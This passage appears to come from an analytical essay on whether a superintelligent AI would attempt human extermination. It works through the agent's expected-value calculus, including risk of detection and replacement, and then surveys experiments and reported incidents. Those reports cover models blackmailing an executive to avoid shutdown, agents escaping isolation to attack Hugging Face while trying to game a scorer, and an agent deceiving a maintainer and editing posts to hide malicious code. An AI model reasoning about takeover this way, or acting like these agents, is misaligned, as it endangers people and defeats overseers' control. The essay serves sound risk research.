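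People might discover the investigation and destroy the agent. If being destroyed has a value of zero for the agent, investigating is worth 75 multiplied by its chance of survival. This is better than a permanent peace as long as the risk of being destroyed is below 20%.

The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the agent's research is. If the research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 68 points, and the agent should accept at most a 12% risk of ruin. If it is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth 61 points, and the acceptable risk falls below 2%. Below about 57% accuracy, the research could not change the agent's decision, so it would be worthless.

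In this example, the option value of waiting makes human extinction more likely. If the agent can't learn more before acting, it compares 55 with 60 and never attempts extermination. If it can, it attempts extermination half the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so the probability that it exterminates humanity rises from zero to 45%.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that cautious AIs might rebel only when nothing could stop them, which would also leave people with fewer failed attempts to learn from. The reply was that such an AI could instead accept payment to reveal its misalignment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. A LessWrong commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubted that a deal with an AI would alarm people as much as a failed takeover, and worried that a cautious AI might be too cautious to make deals at all.

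### What makes waiting dangerous

Developers often replace AI systems, so an agent that waits may be replaced before it can use what it learns. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines AIs that hide goals of their own but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In its fictional example, a model looks in March 2028 for ways to seize power, finds none worth the risk of getting caught, and never tries. By December, the company has deployed a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

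The agent could be replaced whether it is investigating or has given up on extermination, so the risk of replacement lowers the value of permanent peace as well. The agent should then compare waiting, which is worth 75 multiplied by the chance of not being replaced, with acting now, which is worth 55. Waiting is better if the total risk of replacement is below about 27%. If the risk is 5% a month, the agent can spend about six months on its research before the total reaches that level.

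The agent's choice depends heavily on what it loses by being replaced. If its successor would pursue similar goals, so that replacement is worth 50 points instead of 0, the agent should wait unless the risk is above 80%. Redwood considers three ways a successor might serve an earlier AI's goals. The successor might happen to share them, it might reward the earlier AI for its help, or the earlier AI might secretly influence its training. Redwood doubts all three. Two misaligned AIs could easily end up with different goals, and a successor does not help an AI that cares about its own survival. And if the company could not align the first AI, it is unclear why that AI would succeed in aligning the next one while working in secret.

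A company could make waiting safer for its AI models by promising to store old models and run them again later, provided the models believed the promise. Redwood prefers to offer an early AI payment for revealing its misalignment, stopping its sabotage and helping to make its successors safe. Such an AI has few good alternatives, so even one with ambitious goals might accept.

Learning more can also prevent an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. If people and an AI both fear losing a war and neither knows who would win, they might agree to share the world. Once the AI learns that it has a 90% chance of winning, it has much less reason to sign. People who want such an agreement should therefore seek it before the AI learns its odds.

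### Consequences that nobody can foresee

An agent that knew its exact chance of success would still not know all the consequences of succeeding. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children affect countless others. These effects do not fade with time, and we can't expect them to cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

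Greaves argues that such unforeseeable effects are harmless if we compare expected values. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the two cancel out. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides that differ in kind, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out bed nets, for example, saves children from malaria, but it also affects population size, and there are serious arguments about whether that does good or harm.

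Extermination would raise questions of the complex kind. It would leave no one to build the agent a rival, but it would also destroy billions of minds that might discover something the agent had missed. The agent also could not be sure how other civilisations, if there are any, would treat a species-killer. Suppose these considerations leave the value of success somewhere between 50 and 100. If the agent learns that p, the chance of success, is 90%, extermination has an expected value between 45 and 90, and the liberal rule still permits both acts.

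This could favour restraint only if the agent understood the consequences of peace better. It might not, since people's plans are hard to predict. Forethought even finds a slight reason for a cautious AI to take over, since control would leave it less exposed to the unpredictable effects of what others do. Forethought calculates that a small increase in the AI's wages would outweigh this reason.

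Greaves also observes that people face complex cluelessness whenever they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most manage to decide. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If so, it is worse for both options, which makes the agent harder to predict without making it safer.

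A stronger argument for restraint comes from outcomes that the agent has not thought of. It cannot list them, but it can set aside some probability for them. Suppose it thinks extermination has a 75% chance of success if nothing unforeseen happens, and allows a 10% chance of a surprise that could be worth anything from 0 to 100. The attempt is then worth between 67.5 and 77.5. With the same allowance, peace is worth between 54 and 64, so the attempt is still better.

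But the two allowances should probably differ. The agent has never lived without people, so it should expect more surprises from extermination. If it allows a 30% chance of a surprise there, the attempt is worth between 52.5 and 82.5, and the advantage is no longer clear. A mistake would also be harder to correct, because extinction is permanent, whereas the agent could still change its plans after an unpleasant surprise in peacetime. The argument holds even if the agent isn't especially timid, as long as it is honest about how often its past plans have led to something it had not considered.

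### Rehearsing an act that happens once

A superintelligence could reduce its uncertainty by building detailed models of how people behave, drawing on everything they have written about wars and disasters, and testing parts of a plan on a small scale. It would probably estimate its chances far better than any human could.

Some parts of the plan would still be impossible to test. Suppose the agent has rehearsed 18 of a project's 20 steps and gives each a 99% chance of working. The other two depend on how people respond once they realise what is happening, and the agent can only put each one's chance of working between 50% and 95%. If the steps are independent, the project's overall chance of success is between 21% and 75%, a range that still includes the break-even point of 60%. Perfecting the 18 rehearsed steps would only shift the range to 25%–90%.

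The space probes in MIRI's example can work on their first flight partly because planets do not react to them. People would react to an attempt to exterminate them, and an agent might not learn how from small trials, because a community under local threat can expect help from elsewhere. Forethought describes the same difficulty for AI developers, who cannot safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over and must infer what it would do from how it responds to much smaller temptations.

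How much the agent can learn also depends on how it represents its ignorance. If it begins with a range from 0% to 100% for some hypothesis, no ordinary evidence will narrow that range, because updating leaves 0% and 100% unchanged and the probabilities between them still fill the range. An agent that began with a range from 1% to 99% could learn a good deal. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise the bottom of its range to about 91%.

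With imprecise probabilities, new information can make an estimate vaguer. Suppose you know nothing about whether a claim is true. Someone who does know takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side, writes the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads exactly when the claim is true, so your estimate of the chance of heads widens to the full range from 0% to 100%. An agent that reasons this way might expect some of its research to leave it less sure.

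Trials carry their own risk. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than 1% of the time, the agent would need about 300 consecutive tests without a failure. If each test had a one in a thousand chance of exposing its intentions, the chance of exposure over the series would be about 26%. That exceeds the 20% risk the agent could accept for perfect information in the earlier example, and the series would test only one step.

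## What present AI systems show

A real agent may not follow any of the rules for how it should choose when the odds are unknown, but researchers can observe how existing AI agents choose. Most of these agents are language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let them run programs or use the internet. None of the systems studied so far is a superintelligence, and the stakes were a dollar, a prize in an imaginary lottery or a passing grade. Researchers can learn from these agents' behaviour how well they estimate their chances, how they treat risk and whether harm to others holds them back, but not how likely a far more capable agent would be to attempt extermination.

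### Do agents know what they can do?

In the break-even formula, p is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, so an agent that overestimates that chance will attempt things it should not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how well language models estimate their own chances of success.

In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks, asked how likely it was to solve each one, and separately had it try. Every model predicted it would solve more tasks than it did. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although overconfidence fell steadily among Anthropic's Claude models as their general ability rose.

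The second experiment made failure costly. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct answer and losing $1 for a wrong one. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew which tasks it could solve and accepted only those would average $4.50.

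Over 512 such sequences, only some models learned from their failures. GPT-4.1 was about as confident at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become much choosier, accepting only about half the contracts, which is the right proportion. Its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts, even though they had failed about half the tasks they accepted.

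An agent planning an extermination might get fewer than nine tries. The contracts were also very similar, so a model could apply what it learned from one to the next. Failures at small tasks might be much less useful to an agent for judging its chances in a project unlike anything it had done before.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through long software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. This is a problem for any argument that an agent would stop partway through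 an extermination once success became unlikely. An agent with the same bias might instead grow more confident because it had already done so much of the work.

The models' estimates were poor, but the choices they based on them were fairly sensible. An agent that maximises expected utility should accept every contract whose chance of success is above some threshold and decline every contract below it, and the models came close to doing this. A higher threshold means a more cautious model. For example, a model that accepts contracts only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success must be indifferent at exactly 70%, so 0.7 times the value of gaining a dollar equals 0.3 times the harm of losing one. A loss therefore matters to it about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain. By this measure all the models were risk-averse, though most became less so once they were more than $2 in debt.

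Caution can partly make up for overconfidence. In the example where coexistence is worth 60 points and failure nothing, an agent should attempt extermination only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it overestimates its chances by 20 percentage points, it will go ahead even when its true chance is just over 40%. If it also demands a safety margin of 20 percentage points, the two errors cancel and it acts at the right threshold, but the errors may not be the same size.

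An overconfident agent is more likely to attack, and its attacks are more likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues therefore think that poor self-knowledge limits some of the risks from current models, but they warn that self-knowledge could improve rapidly. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. In the first two experiments, they had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before forecasting. This may have made the forecasts worse, although models allowed to reason did no better in the third experiment.

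### Gambles with known and unknown odds

The contracts had definite odds, even if the models misjudged them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test closer to Ellsberg's urn puzzle. A model chooses between two urns of 50 balls and wins the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Most models almost always chose the known urn, avoiding unknown odds much more strongly than people typically do.

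This seems to offer only limited reassurance about an agent considering extermination, which would also face unknown odds. When the prizes are equal and nothing favours either colour, the two urns have the same expected value, so an agent with even a slight dislike of unknown odds would pick the known urn every time. Experimenters could measure the strength of this dislike by raising the prize for the unknown urn until the model switched. The models also always had an option with known odds, whereas an agent might be just as unsure about living with people as about killing them. As we saw earlier, an agent that guards against the worst case may attempt extermination if the worst case for peace looks bad enough.

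The models' attitudes to risk also change with circumstances that should not matter, so these models have no single attitude to risk that we could put into a formula. In *Sparks of Rationality*, steering two small models towards sadness made them less averse to the unknown urn. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares people's survey answers with those that language models gave when simulating them. ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini were both more risk-averse than the real respondents, and their answers differed significantly between the English and Chinese versions of the questions.

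*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have coherent value systems which do more than repeat biases from their training. A model's choices are coherent in this sense if a single set of scores for outcomes can explain them. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Lotteries are a stricter test, because a model that maximises expected utility should value an even chance of two outcomes at the midpoint of their scores.

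These findings are compatible, since a model could rank outcomes consistently while its attitude to risk varied with the wording. But a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is only weak evidence about what a model would do. Someone may reliably say they prefer being fit and still never exercise. To predict an agent's behaviour, we also need to know whether it acts on its ranking when doing so is difficult or risky.

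### Drastic choices in invented crises

Some experiments give a model a chance to do harm and record how often it does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

Critics can fairly call this experiment contrived, because Anthropic left the model few other ways to achieve its goal and put the compromising information where the model would find it. The experiment shows that models will sometimes do serious harm when they have few other options, but not how often they would be in that position in ordinary work. The objection that the models were playing along with a story is less convincing. In a further test, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation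 was real, but in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

A scenario can also make a drastic choice look reasonable from the start. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises. In one of its scenarios, the model reads that the enemy wants to overthrow its government, that its leaders face prison or execution if they lose, and that "all options must be considered". Holding back is then worth so little that even a plan with a poor chance of success is worth trying. A model that escalated would be responding sensibly to the scenario, and its choice would reveal little about how it values an ordinary peace. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a broader set of situations, including arms control.

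More recent tests examine whether models cause harm that nobody asked for. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI says that in other tests, which involved realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised payments or losing data. Both results may be right, since Astra may behave well in settings like those it was trained for and still take drastic steps when given a difficult objective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Good behaviour in office work may not predict how a model will behave in a simulated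 cyberattack, and it is even weaker evidence about a decision on the scale of extermination.

### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, though no one had set up a dilemma for them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts appeared earlier.

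METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to the agents' efforts to cheat on their test. About 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's problems are impossible to solve by the permitted method. The agents found a way to work out the correct answers without solving the problems, but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

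The agents took risks to get a better score, but they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. The scorer they feared did not exist, because OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained their answers.

METR used an AI system to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Many also sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six sought shared infrastructure or login credentials more broadly, and 21 aimed to help other agents. Harming Hugging Face was not among the listed reasons, so the attack seems to have been only a means to an end.

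The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials fits instrumental convergence, since such access could help with many tasks. But they sought it to pass a test, which is very different from trying to take permanent control of the world.

Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help them. They were looking for something interesting to share with the others. In a few cases, though, METR found agents weighing odds explicitly. One considered tampering with its own submission as part of an experiment on the scorer, but abandoned the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%.

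Another agent had a large budget left but thought the scorer would reject its work whatever it did. Other agents urged it to end its run early for the sake of a risky experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The desperate agent in the first example reasons the same way. But this agent was probably wrong about its prospects, because the check it feared did not exist.

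### Did the agents weigh side effects?

The two agents that calculated odds considered the risk to their own tasks and the benefit to other agents. Neither considered the harm to Hugging Face in its calculation.

Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of what METR paraphrases as "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

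METR found that such doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched all the transcripts it had and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

At least some of these agents recognised side effects but gave them little weight. Greater capability might not solve that problem. A more capable agent would foresee more of the damage its plans would cause, but it would avoid that damage only if it cared about it or expected to suffer for it.

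The Hugging Face evidence has serious limits. METR relied on AI systems to analyse most of the records and could check only part of their work by hand. It found several mistakes and expects that more remain. The investigation also did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do more severe harm in other circumstances, so their willingness to break into a company's computers does not show that they would be willing to kill.

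AISI's *Incident Report* describes a second incident later that month, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates may be misleading, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and later agents reused things that earlier ones had left behind.

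In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent apparently took other people's reactions into account, but as obstacles to its plan.

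iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed it was still in a fictional exercise. An agent that thinks the people it deceives are fictional may see no reason to count the harm to them. Even so, an agent that took side effects seriously would have tried harder to find out whether those people were real.

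AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid manipulating people. But according to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that were part of the exercise and several systems that were not. In some runs, a setup error made the task appear impossible within the rules. Many of the Hugging Face attackers also had impossible tasks. When an agent appears to have nothing to gain by obeying the rules, even a small chance of success by breaking them can seem worthwhile. This doesn't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

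### Two ways to read the evidence

One reading is that careful expected-value reasoning is a poor model of how AI agents behave. Existing agents' attitudes to risk change with the language of a question, and hundreds of them joined an attack that many could not clearly justify in terms of their own goals. If later agents are similar, we cannot tell from the expected value of extermination whether an agent would attempt it. An agent might reject extermination despite a favorable expected value because it had picked up a human reluctance to kill, or make a hopeless attempt because it misjudged the odds or followed its peers. An argument that extermination has a poor expected value would then offer less protection than it seems to, since the agent might never reach that conclusion.

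On the other reading, agents will come closer to the model as they become more capable. In the contracts experiment, the AI systems already chose fairly sensibly given their own estimates, and their main weakness was the estimates, which more experience and better training could correct. An agent with much to gain from acting well under uncertainty also has a reason to improve its estimates. If this reading is right, deterrence and trade should work better on later agents than on present ones, but later agents would also be better at recognising when they could safely attack.

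The evidence so far gives the second reading only mixed support. Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but most of the other models showed no such trend, and the ability to reason before answering did not help. Repeating the contracts experiment with each new generation of models would show whether their estimates become more accurate as their abilities improve. It would not show how they judge probabilities they have never been able to test, or how much weight they give to effects on others.
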